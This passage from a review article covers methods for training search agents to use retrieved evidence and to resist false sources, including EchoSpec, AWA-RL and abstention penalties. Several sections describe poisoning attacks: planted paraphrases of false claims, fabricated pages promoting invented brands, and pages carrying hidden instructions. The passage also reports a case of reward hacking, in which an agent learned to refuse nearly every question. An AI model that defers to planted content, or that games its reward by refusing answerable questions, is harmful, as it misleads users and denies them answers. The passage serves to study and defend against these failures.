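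**Hiding the passages from the next step.** CIPO, the method from *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, extends the comparison to the intermediate steps of a search. After each search, the agent writes some reasoning and its next query, *a*. The program calculates the probability of this text twice, once normally and once with the latest passages hidden from the model's attention:

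score = [log *p*(*a*, passages visible) − log *p*(*a*, passages hidden)] / number of tokens in *a*

The words the agent wrote stay the same in both calculations, so the method needs no judge and no additional attempts. A score near zero means that the agent would probably have written the same text without the passages, as it might if it had searched only to confirm a guess. The program standardises these scores within each group of attempts, does the same with the outcome rewards, and adds them up for each turn, with a discount for later turns:

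*A*ₜ = Σ γ^(*j* − *t*) × *r*ⱼ, summed over all turns *j* from *t* to the end

Here *r*ⱼ is the standardised score for turn *j*, or the standardised outcome reward if *j* is the last turn, and γ is the discount factor.

Under the researchers' numbering of turns, the score for using a passage counts towards the turn whose query found it and earlier turns, but not the turn that used it. If their program follows the printed formula, training teaches the agent more about finding passages that will influence it than about letting passages influence it. The researchers report that CIPO made agents less likely to reason from memory alone and outperformed earlier methods on most of the seven question sets.

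Unlike the other rewards, CIPO's intermediate reward measures how much the passages change what the agent does, whatever the direction of the change. Averaged over everything the agent might write, it equals the KL divergence between the agent's behaviour with and without the passages. An agent that wrote "the page gives 97 billion neurons, but I remember 86 billion" would also score well, because it would be very unlikely to write that sentence without the page. The reward can therefore encourage an agent to doubt a passage as well as to believe it, but it gives no extra credit when the doubt is justified.

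### False passages in training

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of including false passages in training. They chose 5% of the training questions, about 8,500 if they used the full set, on obscure subjects that the model could answer from memory. They replaced the correct evidence for each question with misleading information and trained four agents on the altered data. An agent could earn the full reward by relying on its memory, but would earn nothing for an answer based on the misleading passages.

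| Agent | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, 5% false | Fabrication, normal training | Fabrication, 5% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.5% | 37.6% | 16.08% | 18.23% |
| IKEA | 40.2% | 36.4% | 13.19% | 14.98% |
| AutoRefine | 42.5% | 39.2% | 11.45% | 12.96% |
| SOAR | 44.8% | 42.9% | 4.05% | 4.38% |

The table's accuracy figures match the researchers' other results for the larger model, but its fabrication figures match those for the smaller one, so the two sets of figures probably describe different agents.

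Search-R1's fabrication rate rose by 2.15 points and SOAR's by 0.33. The researchers conclude that the other agents learned from the false passages to distrust their search results and fall back on memory, and that SOAR resisted this. All three of the other agents did fabricate more, which fits that account. But SOAR also fabricated less to begin with, and the gap is much smaller in relative terms. Its rate rose by 8%, compared with 13% to 14% for the others. The researchers describe averaging several evaluation runs but not several training runs, so a change of 0.33 points could be due to chance.

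Training with false passages on only one question in twenty lowered Search-R1's accuracy by 3.9 points overall and by 5.2 points on questions that require several facts. The agents seem to have learned to rely less on passages in general, because if they had learned to recognise false ones, they should have done about as well as before on ordinary ones. A developer who adds a few false passages to the training data to make an agent more discerning could get a less accurate agent that makes up more evidence.

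SOAR's stability can also be read less favourably. On the altered questions, the correct response was to declare "internal" and answer from memory. An agent that changed little may have kept a good habit, or it may have failed to learn when its memory was the better source. The researchers don't report which source SOAR chose on these questions, and they don't describe giving any of the agents false passages during the test. The experiment therefore shows how false passages in training affected an agent's use of good evidence, but it doesn't show whether they made any of the agents harder to fool.

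### When the passage itself is wrong

All five methods reward some connection between the agent's output and its sources, and they separately reward correctness. Only the correctness reward depends on whether the output is true, so the effect of a false passage depends on how each method combines the two rewards.

Suppose that a passage gives the false figure of 97 billion neurons and the reference answer is 86 billion. One attempt copies the passage and cites it properly. Another remembers the right figure and rejects the passage. The table shows what each would earn:

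| Reward | Copies "97 billion" | Remembers "86 billion" |
|---|---|---|
| SOAR | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| VERITAS | 0.07 | 1.02 |
| Proof-of-Use, early in training (*α* = 0.9) | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Proof-of-Use, late in training (*α* = 0.1) | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| CTRL-RAG, document reward alone | 2.19 | 0 |
| CTRL-RAG, multiplied by correctness | 0 | 0 |

These figures are based on the assumptions that both attempts have a sensitivity score of 0.6 in Proof-of-Use and that the VERITAS judge rejects reasoning that overrides the passage. For CTRL-RAG, the assumptions are that the training data wrongly label the false passage as a supporting document, that this passage raises the probability of "97 billion" from 0.01 to 0.8 and lowers that of "86 billion" from 0.5 to 0.1, and that both answers are four tokens long.

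When a retrieved document is wrong, SOAR and VERITAS clearly favour the true answer over the one copied from the document, because they give correctness most of the weight. Proof-of-Use favours the copied answer at first and the true one later. CTRL-RAG's document reward goes only to the copied answer, and Tan and colleagues recognise that a model can therefore be "faithfully wrong". Multiplying this reward by correctness removes it for the copied answer, but the true answer still gets none because it doesn't depend on the document. The researchers acknowledge that their method may penalise a model for contradicting a wrong document.

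The table also depends on the model remembering the right answer in at least one attempt. If it never does, every attempt earns the same reward for correctness, and the other parts of the reward decide the update. Suppose in a group of five SOAR attempts, four copy "97 billion" and declare "external", and the fifth uses the right format but declines to answer. The four earn 0.3 and the fifth earns 0.2. After GRPO's scaling, the advantages are +0.5 and −2, the same as in the earlier ReSearch example, so the small weight on source matching offers no protection.

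Such questions were probably rare in training, because SOAR and VERITAS used the same question sets and copy of Wikipedia as Search-R1, and that copy seldom contradicts the reference answers.

None of the main experiments with SOAR, VERITAS, Proof-of-Use and CTRL-RAG measured how often the trained model repeats false passages it is given. Huang and colleagues name malicious misinformation as a subject for future work. They tested SOAR on the live web, where it answered 25.2% of WebWalkerQA questions correctly, compared with 21.1% for Search-R1, but they didn't examine how it handled unreliable pages.

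Proof-of-Use and CTRL-RAG seem likely to increase the model's deference to retrieved text, since both reward it for changing its output when that text changes. SOAR's effect is harder to predict. Its agent has its own recollection alongside the passages and can choose between them, which might help it detect a false figure about a familiar subject. The planted claims that misled Search-R1 in Yang and colleagues' experiments would be a good test of all these methods.

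Rewarding faithfulness can still be worthwhile, even though it doesn't protect against false sources. If an agent cites a page for "97 billion", a reader can open the page and discover that the figure is wrong, but if the agent invents its evidence, the reader has nothing to check. An agent also can't compare two sources without reading them. These rewards can teach it to read them, but it needs some other basis for choosing between them.

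### Choosing sources before reading them

WebFilter (2025) tries to keep unreliable text from reaching the agent, whereas the other methods reward an agent for using whatever the search returned. WebFilter trains the agent to restrict its queries to particular sources, and it filters out content that appears unreliable.

The agent makes the first decision about reliability when it chooses where to search, and the filter makes the second when it discards content. When the agent restricts a query to certain sites, it judges publishers rather than individual claims. An agent that searched only established cooking sites would not have seen the Reddit comment about glue, but it would also miss a correct answer that appeared only on a forum and accept a mistake on a site it had chosen. Schuster and colleagues found that models favour government sources and newspapers, so an agent might choose those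 sites without further training.

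## Training with planted false claims, deleted evidence and a penalty for wrong answers

An agent that prefers encyclopedias to forums will still answer incorrectly if copies of a false claim fill its search results before the encyclopedia page appears. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens to existing agents and designed a training method, EchoSpec, to prevent it.

### When copies outnumber the source

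Yang and colleagues' audit uses 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue that each require several facts. One asks when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. That person was William Randolph Hearst, and his Wikipedia article gives the year as 1887. The researchers added one, three or eight short paraphrases of a false claim, in this case that the year was 1890, to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They left the original passages in place, so an agent could still find the right answer. Each search returned three passages, and an agent could search up to four times.

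Search-R1 searched once, read three of the copies and answered "1890". Across five untrained models and seven published search agents, eight copies overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that were correct with the original collection. Larger models did no better, with deference at 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 63% for Qwen2.5-32B. Even one copy overturned 29% to 48% of the correct answers from Search-R1 and three of the untrained models.

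Outcome rewards don't cure deference, and whether they worsen it seems to depend on the model. When Yang and colleagues trained models themselves with exact-match rewards, deference to eight copies rose from 58.8% to 67.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.5% to 71.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, but fell from 70.0% to 66.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that outcome rewards make deference worse because Search-R1 deferred four to five points more than its base model, but that comparison is weak evidence. Deference counts only questions that an agent could answer in the first place, about 200 for Qwen2.5-7B and 300 for Search-R1, so the gap is only about one standard error. The base model's prompt also allowed it to abstain, while Search-R1's official prompt didn't.

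Their effect on abstention is much larger. For another version of the test, Yang and colleagues deleted the main passage, then removed related passages that contained the answer until they found no more. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions before exact-match training and on 3% to 14% after 100 steps of it. But the models in the audit abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often with the evidence deleted than with it intact, so most of their abstentions, including those that training removed, had little to do with whether the evidence was there.

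### The same loss in mathematics

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had already found that reinforcement learning makes models answer "I don't know" less often. They trained four small open-weight models on competition mathematics with a reward for correct answers, then tested them on problems that have no answer. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% before training and 8% afterwards.

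Their remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and reward the model for refusing them. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by altering solvable problems. One problem asked which number had been erased from a list of consecutive integers starting at 1, given the average of the rest. o3-mini removed the information that the list starts at 1, which left several possible answers. A model with ordinary training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37, while one trained on the altered problems said that it didn't know. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the alterations by hand and found that about 13% had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem.

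With this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 73% on new unanswerable maths problems and from 1% to 94% on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Song and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge, but every answerable question in their tests was mathematical. A model that refused everything except maths problems would have scored 100% on the factual set, and the results don't rule out that Qwen had partly learned to do this.

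The remedy also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, from 90% to 88% on primary-school problems and from 55% to 47% on a set of 40 competition problems. The 10% mixture had little effect on the smallest model, which began to refuse reliably only when 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

### Stopping before the evidence appears

In Yang and colleagues' audit, agents deferred to the false claim much less often when they had retrieved the main passage. With eight copies of the claim in the collection, three agents based on Qwen2.5-7B deferred on 25% to 34% of questions when they had retrieved the passage and on 70% to 85% when they hadn't. Once an agent had the passage, eight copies misled it about as often as one did. The extra copies did their damage by reducing the share of attempts that retrieved the passage, from 53–72% with one copy to 20–31% with eight.

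This comparison alone can't prove that finding the passage is what helps, since agents may find it more often on easier questions. Forcing an agent to keep searching is a better test. Yang and colleagues made Search-R1 search at least three times before answering. In all three columns below, the search engine skipped passages that it had already returned during the same attempt. The figures are percentages of deference:

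| Copies of the false claim | Search-R1 | Search-R1, at least three searches | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3 | 20.2 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 59.6 | 36.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 | 64.4 | 55.5 | 28.9 |

With one copy of the claim, forced searching halved deference and brought an unmodified agent most of the way to EchoSpec's result, which is good evidence that agents stop searching too early. It helped much less with eight copies. This may be because three searches return only nine passages, and the copies can fill eight of those places if every query is about the claim, so the agent has to search for something else.

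Planted false claims often misled Search-R1. One question asked who wrote the song performed by the singer of "The Story". The planted passages named Tim Hanseroth, who plays in Brandi Carlile's band, and Search-R1's second query was "Tim Hanseroth". The results showed that he wrote songs for Carlile, and Search-R1 gave his name. The right answer was his twin brother Phil, whom the article about the song names as its writer.

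### Collections with a known right answer

EchoSpec trains agents on the altered collections introduced earlier, in which true and false claims share their wording. The table applies the five changes to the question about Hearst and gives each one's share of the altered collections used in reinforcement learning:

| Change to the collection | Right response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the Hearst article | 1887 | 10% |
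| Add copies of the claim "1890" | 1887 | 40% |
| Add copies of the claim "1887" | 1887 | 15% |
| Edit the Hearst article to say 1890 | 1890 | 10% |
| Delete the evidence | Abstain | 25% |

Untrained models seldom search past a page of copies, so reinforcement learning has little persistent searching to strengthen. Yang and colleagues therefore start with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of it. Qwen2.5-32B wrote these using a hidden note that listed the articles leading to the answer. Without the note, it deferred as often as the smaller models. The researchers kept an attempt only if it retrieved the main passage and gave the right answer or, where they had deleted the evidence, abstained after at least three searches. They also filtered out attempts that visibly used the note, which left 3,582 demonstrations. Nearly half of them used the original collection, 940 contained false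 claims and 246 had the evidence deleted.

A good demonstration for the Hearst question would follow the finished agent's route. The agent searched for Flannery and found his article among the copies. It then looked up Hearst's biography, searched for when he entered publishing and found the year 1887.

### A price for wrong answers

After the demonstrations, the agent goes through 200 steps of reinforcement learning with this reward:

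| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, main passage retrieved | 1 |
| Right answer, main passage not retrieved | 0.25 |
| Abstention when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Abstention when the evidence is available | 0 |
| Any other answer | −*λ*, with *λ* = 0.1 |

The agent also gets a bonus of 0.3 for retrieving the main passage and up to 0.15 for the articles that lead to it. The bonus is the same whether the agent then answers or abstains, so it encourages searching without affecting that choice.

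Suppose the agent has retrieved the main passage and its answer has probability *p* of being right. Answering earns *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*) on average, and abstaining earns 0. The agent should therefore answer when:

*p*(1 + *λ*) − *λ* > 0, or *p* > *λ* / (1 + *λ*)

The first section applied this rule to penalties of one and three points. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trace it to work by Chow in 1970 on when a recognition system should decline to decide. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) turns it round for use in test instructions: to make a model answer only when it is more than *t* confident, deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. That gives a deduction of 9 for *t* = 0.9. (For *t* = 0.75, the paper lists a deduction of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

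With *λ* at 0.1, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, so the agent should answer even if it expects to be wrong nine times in ten. Without the main passage, the reward for a right answer is only 0.25, which raises the threshold to 0.1/0.35, or about 29%.

Both thresholds assume that the evidence is somewhere in the collection, but an agent that hasn't found it can't know that. If there is a one-in-four chance that the trainers have deleted it, abstaining earns 0.25 on average. Answering earns at most 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.1, or about 0.16, even if the agent is certain to be right whenever the evidence exists. Once the chance of deletion passes about 19%, abstaining is better at any level of confidence. One training attempt in eight used a collection with the evidence deleted, and the share must have been higher among attempts that failed to find the main passage. To maximize its reward,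 an agent therefore has to be far more cautious than a threshold of 9% suggests.

### How GRPO's scaling erases the penalty

This design would not work with standard GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose the model attempts a question six times with the evidence available, abstaining twice and answering wrongly four times. This example leaves out the bonus for searching.

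- The mean reward is −4*λ*/6, or −0.67*λ*.
- The standard deviation is 0.47*λ*.
- Each abstention has an advantage of 0.67*λ* / 0.47*λ* = +1.41.
- Each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.33*λ* / 0.47*λ* = −0.71.

The penalty *λ* cancels out under this scaling, so the update would be the same whether *λ* were 0.1 or 10. A penalty that the designers meant to be small then strongly encourages the agent to abstain on every question it fails. When Yang and colleagues tried this scaling with *λ* at 0.1, abstention on answerable questions rose to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps.

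EchoSpec subtracts the mean but doesn't divide. The advantages in the example are then +0.067 and −0.033, small enough for occasional successes on other questions to outweigh them. With this change, the size of the penalty controlled how often the model abstained. As Yang and colleagues raised *λ* from 0 to 0.2 in a series of runs without demonstrations, abstention on questions with deleted evidence rose from 31% to 45%, while accuracy on the original collection fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

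Che and colleagues show that once a model abstains nearly every time, the scaling gives right and wrong answers equal weight, as if the penalty were 1. A group of *G* attempts then contains at most one answer, whose advantage is √(*G* − 1) if it is right and −√(*G* − 1) if it is wrong. The model therefore learns to answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. With EchoSpec's *λ*, that would move the threshold from 9% to 50%.

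Che and colleagues also found that, without this scaling, a penalty can make a model stop answering. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. Within ten updates, the typical probability of answering an easy question fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the ability to answer correctly. In a matching run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. This suggests that training on the hard questions had made the first model stop answering altogether. Adding the usual KL term, which is meant to keep a model near its original behaviour, didn't make it start answering again. Che and colleagues prove that the term's effect fades along with the reward's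 as answers become rare.

None of these questions involved retrieval, and the researchers designed the mixture to produce the problem. A low penalty makes the problem less likely, because with *λ* at 0.1, answering everything loses points only if fewer than about one in eleven answers is right. Che and colleagues instead recommend having the model always answer during training and also report its confidence. The developer then decides how confident the model must be for users to see the answer.

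### Setting the reward for abstention question by question

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) rewards abstention instead of penalizing errors. Its method, abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *r* for an abstention, so the agent should answer when its probability of being right, *p*, is above *r*. A penalty of *λ* for wrong answers is equivalent to an abstention reward of *λ*/(1 + *λ*), so EchoSpec's penalty of 0.1 corresponds to a reward of about 0.09.

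When Zhang and colleagues trained a search agent from scratch with *r* fixed at only 0.05, it ended up refusing 99.9% of the questions. With *r* at 0, the same agent had answered 49% correctly, so refusing lost it a great deal of reward. They call this reward hacking. GRPO's scaling is a likely cause. They standardised the rewards within each group, so in a group with no right answer, an abstention gets the same advantage whether *r* is 0.05 or 0.9. An agent that has just begun training will produce many such groups. Agents that had first learned to search from demonstrations didn't collapse, and refused 24% of the questions with *r* at 0.2.

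AWA-RL sets *r* separately for each question, based on how often an earlier version of the agent answered it correctly:

*r* = 1 − *s*^*γ*

Here *s* is the earlier success rate, with a minimum of 0.05, and *γ* is a setting between 0 and 1 that the researchers call courage. At *γ* = 0.2, which worked best, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question with a success rate of 5%, 0.21 at 30% and 0.07 at 70%. If the agent's chance of being right hasn't changed since *s* was measured, it should answer when that chance is above about 25%. The program also lowers *r* when the agent abstains more often than expected and raises it when the agent abstains less often.

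The results for agents that started from demonstrations show the benefit. Precision is the share of right answers among the questions that the agent chose to answer:

| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy | Refusals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| AWA-RL, *γ* = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

AWA-RL raised precision by ten points and lowered accuracy by about two, a better trade-off than the fixed reward gave. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding unanswerable questions, much as Song and colleagues had done in mathematics. When these made up 30% of the training set, an agent trained from scratch refused 52% of the test questions, while one that started from demonstrations refused only 2%. Adding unanswerable questions apparently requires more care with search agents than in mathematics.

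The agent searched Wikipedia during training, so it learned to abstain when it found too little evidence, not when it found false evidence. In Yang and colleagues' audit of the published AWA-RL agent, eight copies of a false claim overturned 58.6% of its correct answers, and it never explicitly abstained on the deleted-evidence questions they examined. The audit was a hard test for the agent, which had trained with up to 20 turns and five passages per search. In 60% of its attempts at the deleted-evidence questions, it was still requesting a fifth search when it reached the audit's limit of four. It also abstained on about 1% or less of ordinary questions, compared with the 19% that Zhang and colleagues report, so the published agent or the way Yang and colleagues ran it may not match the original experiments.

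### What EchoSpec achieved

The next table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B. TrustRAG is a filter that groups similar passages and removes suspicious clusters before the model reads the rest. It does not train the model.

| | Deference, one copy | Deference, eight copies | Accuracy, eight copies | Abstention, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.9% | 58.8% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Untrained, with TrustRAG | 35.4% | 22.8% | 9.4% | 48.0% |
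| Exact-match training | 35.2% | 67.7% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| EchoSpec, reinforcement learning only | 45.4% | 69.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| EchoSpec, demonstrations only | 20.8% | 47.2% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 16.7% | 37.6% |
| EchoSpec, with TrustRAG | 13.8% | 12.8% | 19.0% | 36.5% |

EchoSpec halved deference to eight copies of a planted claim and tripled accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B had nearly the same results after training, with deference of 30.6%, and the trained Qwen agent did about as well with two search engines it hadn't used before. TrustRAG alone did better than EchoSpec against eight copies, which form an obvious cluster, but much worse against one. The two methods work well together.

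The agent's accuracy of 16.7% with the copies present is still about two-fifths lower than the 27.3% it reached with the original collection. Deference accounts for most of the loss, and the rest must be abstentions or other mistakes.

The demonstrations did more than the reward to reduce deference. Reinforcement learning without them left deference at 69.4%, presumably because the agent almost never got past the copies and so had almost no success to reinforce. It also mattered who wrote the demonstrations, since deference was 51.5% when the 7B model wrote its own with the same hidden note. The penalty for wrong answers affected caution rather than deference. In a single run without the penalty (*λ* = 0), deference to eight copies was 29.3%, almost the same as with it, but abstention on deleted evidence dropped to 20.6%. Removing the bonus for searching, or giving full credit for answers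 found without the main passage, changed deference to eight copies by less than the usual variation between runs.

EchoSpec's Qwen agent abstained on 37.6% of the questions when the evidence was missing and on 27.8% when it was present. That gap of about ten points is at the top of the range for the models in the original audit, so training seems to have restored abstention without making the agent much better at recognizing when evidence was missing. The Llama agent did better, abstaining on 52.5% of the questions without the evidence and 25.0% with it.

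On seven ordinary question sets, the questions the Qwen agent refused were generally harder than those it attempted. Search-R1 correctly answered 44% of the questions that EchoSpec attempted and 22% of those it refused. The 22% rate is well above the nominal threshold of 9%, so the agent refused many questions that were worth attempting under that rule. The rate is closer to the 29% threshold for answers without the main passage.

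### Learning to look for a kind of source

Lower deference could mean that the agent checks claims against the main passage, or that it has learned to recognise planted text. Yang and colleagues' two sets of test questions help to separate these explanations. Qwen3-32B wrote the planted claims for one set and for the training data, while Phi-4, a model from another family, wrote those for the other set. The table shows deference to eight copies:

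| | Claims by Qwen3-32B | Claims by Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| EchoSpec | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| EchoSpec, main passage found | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| EchoSpec, main passage missed | 31.9% | 57.0% |

EchoSpec deferred twice as often to the unfamiliar writer, although it found the main passage almost as often (24% of attempts, compared with 28%). The questions differ between the sets, but the untrained model resisted the false claims about equally well in both. When the agent had the main passage, it mostly overruled the copies, whoever wrote them. When it didn't, much of its resistance depended on the familiar phrasing. It abstained in 31% of those cases with Qwen's claims and in 15% with Phi-4's. The agent therefore learned a way of finding and using the main passage that carries over to new claims, but it also learned to suspect one writer's style, and most of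 that suspicion didn't extend to the other writer.

The training also rewards the agent for repeating a false answer from an edited passage, so even perfect checking against the main passage wouldn't amount to detecting falsehoods. With the original passages, the agent correctly answered 25.9% of the questions in one set and 28.6% in the other. After Yang and colleagues edited the main passage, it gave the new answer to only 13.5% and 16.9%. They explain that it sometimes abstained when an edited passage contradicted its memory. Abstaining counts as a failure in this test, but it is a sensible response to an encyclopedia page that somebody has tampered with.

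The method also depends on the main passage looking different from the planted ones. True and false claims are worded alike, but both are bare statements, while the main passage comes from a full Wikipedia article. An agent can do well by ignoring bare statements and searching for an article about the right person. This habit is useful against copied rumours and thin web pages, but none of the test collections contains a detailed forged biography of Hearst, with the wrong year, alongside the real one.

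## Whether reasoning before the answer makes models harder to mislead

EchoSpec's agent needed thousands of demonstrations and 200 steps of reinforcement learning to avoid being misled by copies of a false claim. Many current models already write out intermediate steps before they answer, which their developers trained them to do mainly on mathematics and programming. A model can use these steps to compare sources, notice gaps and plan another search, so they could help it catch a false page without special training.

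*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models as search agents, testing most of them in September 2025. The agents answered 300 harmless questions, with one unreliable page, written by a language model, added to the five genuine results of their first search. The pages contained misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful advice or hidden instructions, and an attack succeeded if the agent's response showed the intended harm. Reasoning models were generally harder to mislead. When agents could search up to three times, 77.8% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't reason before answering, and 4.6% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. But these models also differ in size, age and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

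Some of the advantage may come from searching more. When GPT-4.1-mini could stop early, it failed about 74% of the time, whether its limit was three, six or nine searches. When Dong and colleagues made it use every search, it failed 49.9% of the time with three searches, 43.7% with six and 36.7% with nine. Search-R1 also stopped too early in Yang and colleagues' tests. However, Dong and colleagues put the planted page only in the first set of results, so each further search added genuine pages rather than more copies of the planted one.

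### Invented brands, promoted in three ways

In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation in China invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and planted expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it on the web. Several chatbots then recommended it. Bi, Wang and colleagues built a controlled version of this trick in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (September 2026).

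They invented 154 brands in eight product categories, including sunscreen, power banks and liver supplements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then produced 770 pages promoting the brands at each of three levels, about half from scratch and half by inserting the claim into a real page. The researchers mixed these with 72,039 genuine pages. The brands and the false claims stayed the same at every level, and only the presentation changed:

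| Level | How the pages present the claim | Average fooled rate, standard prompt | Average fooled rate, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare assertion, often in a personal or community post | 43% | 29% |
| 2 | Embedded in a plausible guide, ranking or review | 48% | 36% |
| 3 | Backed by ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback on several kinds of page | 51% | 39% |

Early versions of the third level failed because they repeated words such as "official" and "patented", which led the models to treat them as suspect. The final pages used such words sparingly and supported one another without repeating the same sentences.

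Ten models answered the same 120 questions, half of which asked for recommendations or comparisons and half for verification. Searches returned only titles, addresses and dates, so an agent had to open a page to read it, and it had ten rounds to do so. The cautious prompt told the agent to be wary of unfamiliar brands and to check important claims against independent sources.

The fooled rate is the share of attempts in which the final answer recommended a fake brand, even as weakly as "worth considering". It counts only attempts in which the agent saw a planted page or search result naming the brand. A separate model, GPT-5.5, also scored each attempt from 0 to 2 for how well the agent recognised that the evidence was unreliable.

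### Reasoning switched on and off

Bi and colleagues then ran two open-weight models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping the questions, pages, prompts and tools the same. These are the results over all three levels:

| Model and prompt | Fooled rate, reasoning off | Fooled rate, reasoning on | Recognition, off | Recognition, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3, standard | 47.8% | 38.1% | 0.50 | 1.33 |
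| Kimi-K3, cautious | 30.1% | 21.3% | 1.34 | 1.97 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, standard | 50.3% | 34.2% | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, cautious | 43.3% | 23.5% | 1.49 | 1.91 |

Reasoning helped in all four comparisons, which is much better evidence than a comparison between different models. The warning in the prompt was still useful, since both models did best with reasoning and the cautious prompt together. For Kimi-K3, the cautious prompt without reasoning worked better than reasoning with the standard prompt (30.1% versus 38.1%). For Qwen, reasoning worked better than the cautious prompt.

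The comparison covers only two models. The percentages imply about 190 attempts per condition, on roughly 64 questions that were reused at each level. Qwen's gains of 16 to 20 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but Kimi-K3's gains of about nine points are less certain. The comparison also does not show whether the models judged the same pages better or read more pages.

### What "reasoning erosion" means

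The same study uses the term "reasoning erosion" for the fall in the recognition score as the planted pages became more sophisticated. The term doesn't mean that longer reasoning makes a model worse, or that agents search less. With the standard prompt, the average score over ten models fell from 1.02 at the first level of sophistication to 0.33 at the third. With the cautious prompt, it fell by 0.51.

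Both findings can be true because one compares different pages using the same model, while the other compares reasoning modes on the same pages. Reasoning can help a model catch more forged pages, even if it catches fewer as the forgeries improve, with or without reasoning.

Bi and colleagues conclude that reasoning partly counteracts the decline in recognition. Reasoning raised the average recognition score, but the results combine the three levels, so they don't show whether it slowed the decline from one level to the next. The decline varied between models. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.8's fooled rate rose from 29.7% at the first level to 51.6% at the third, while Kimi-K3's fell from 37.5% to 35.9%.

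### Recognising a bad source and still using it

A model can write in its reasoning that a page looks unreliable and then recommend the product anyway. The cautious prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's recognition score from 1.09 to 1.55, but the model's fooled rate stayed at 33.3% on the first level and rose from 47.6% to 49.2% on the second. MiniMax-M3's recognition score rose from 0.52 to 1.36, while its fooled rate on the third level fell only from 40.3% to 38.1%. Some of these answers may have recommended a brand with a warning, which would count as fooled and still earn credit for recognition.

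Bi and colleagues compared agents that could search and open pages repeatedly with agents that had to answer from one set of full pages. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B were both fooled less often with repeated searching, whichever prompt they were given, but their recognition scores barely changed. An agent can apparently avoid a fake brand because it finds better alternatives, without noticing anything wrong with the planted page.

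Checking a claim doesn't guarantee a correction either. The researchers counted an attempt as verified if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a genuine page it hadn't seen before. The cautious prompt raised the share of verified attempts from about 2% to 17%. That share was the same at every level, but agents were still fooled more often by the better pages at higher levels. Only 23 attempts with the cautious prompt first accepted a brand and then verified it, and 17 of these ended without a recommendation.

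Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found a similar gap in deep-research systems, which plan an investigation, search many times and write a report. For each of 100 research tasks, they devised a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. They kept only the 5,933 documents that five models with search tools all classified as misleading.

The researchers then planted these documents in the search results of two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each system with three of the five models that had checked them. No report adopted the false conclusion without a planted document, but 54.7% did with one. The models thus accepted claims during research that they had rejected as checkers. The checkers' unanimous rejection doesn't measure how well models detect falsehoods, though, because the researchers had revised or removed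 any document that a checker accepted.

More copies made little difference, with adoption peaking at 61.0% for three documents. Timing mattered far more. Adoption averaged 40.5% when the documents arrived before the research began, 44.2% when they arrived midway and 85.5% when they arrived just before the final synthesis. An agent that sees a false document early has time to find something that contradicts it, but at the end it can only judge the document by reasoning, which usually failed in this test.

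A document's format and source also affected how often the systems adopted its false conclusion. When the sources were the most authoritative institutions, the adoption rate was 61.0% for documents written as research papers and 37.5% for social-media posts. In a separate test, Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the source was a high-authority institution and in 8% when it was a low-authority one.

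Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow, where three planted documents produced adoption rates of 60% to 76%. Prompting the models to verify information throughout the research lowered the rates to between 37% and 57%. Adding a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered them to between 20% and 58%. Using both defences worked best for two of the models but left the third, Intern-S1-Pro, at 62%, worse than with either defence alone. The checking agent used the same search results, so it could find the planted documents again and rely on them.

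Dong and colleagues describe such failures as a knowledge-action gap. Warning an agent in its prompt about unreliable websites did little. Using GPT-4.1-mini as a separate filter roughly halved the success of the attacks, so the model could identify some bad pages when that was its only task. But the filter caught only 44.2% of the bad pages, and the model may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the others.

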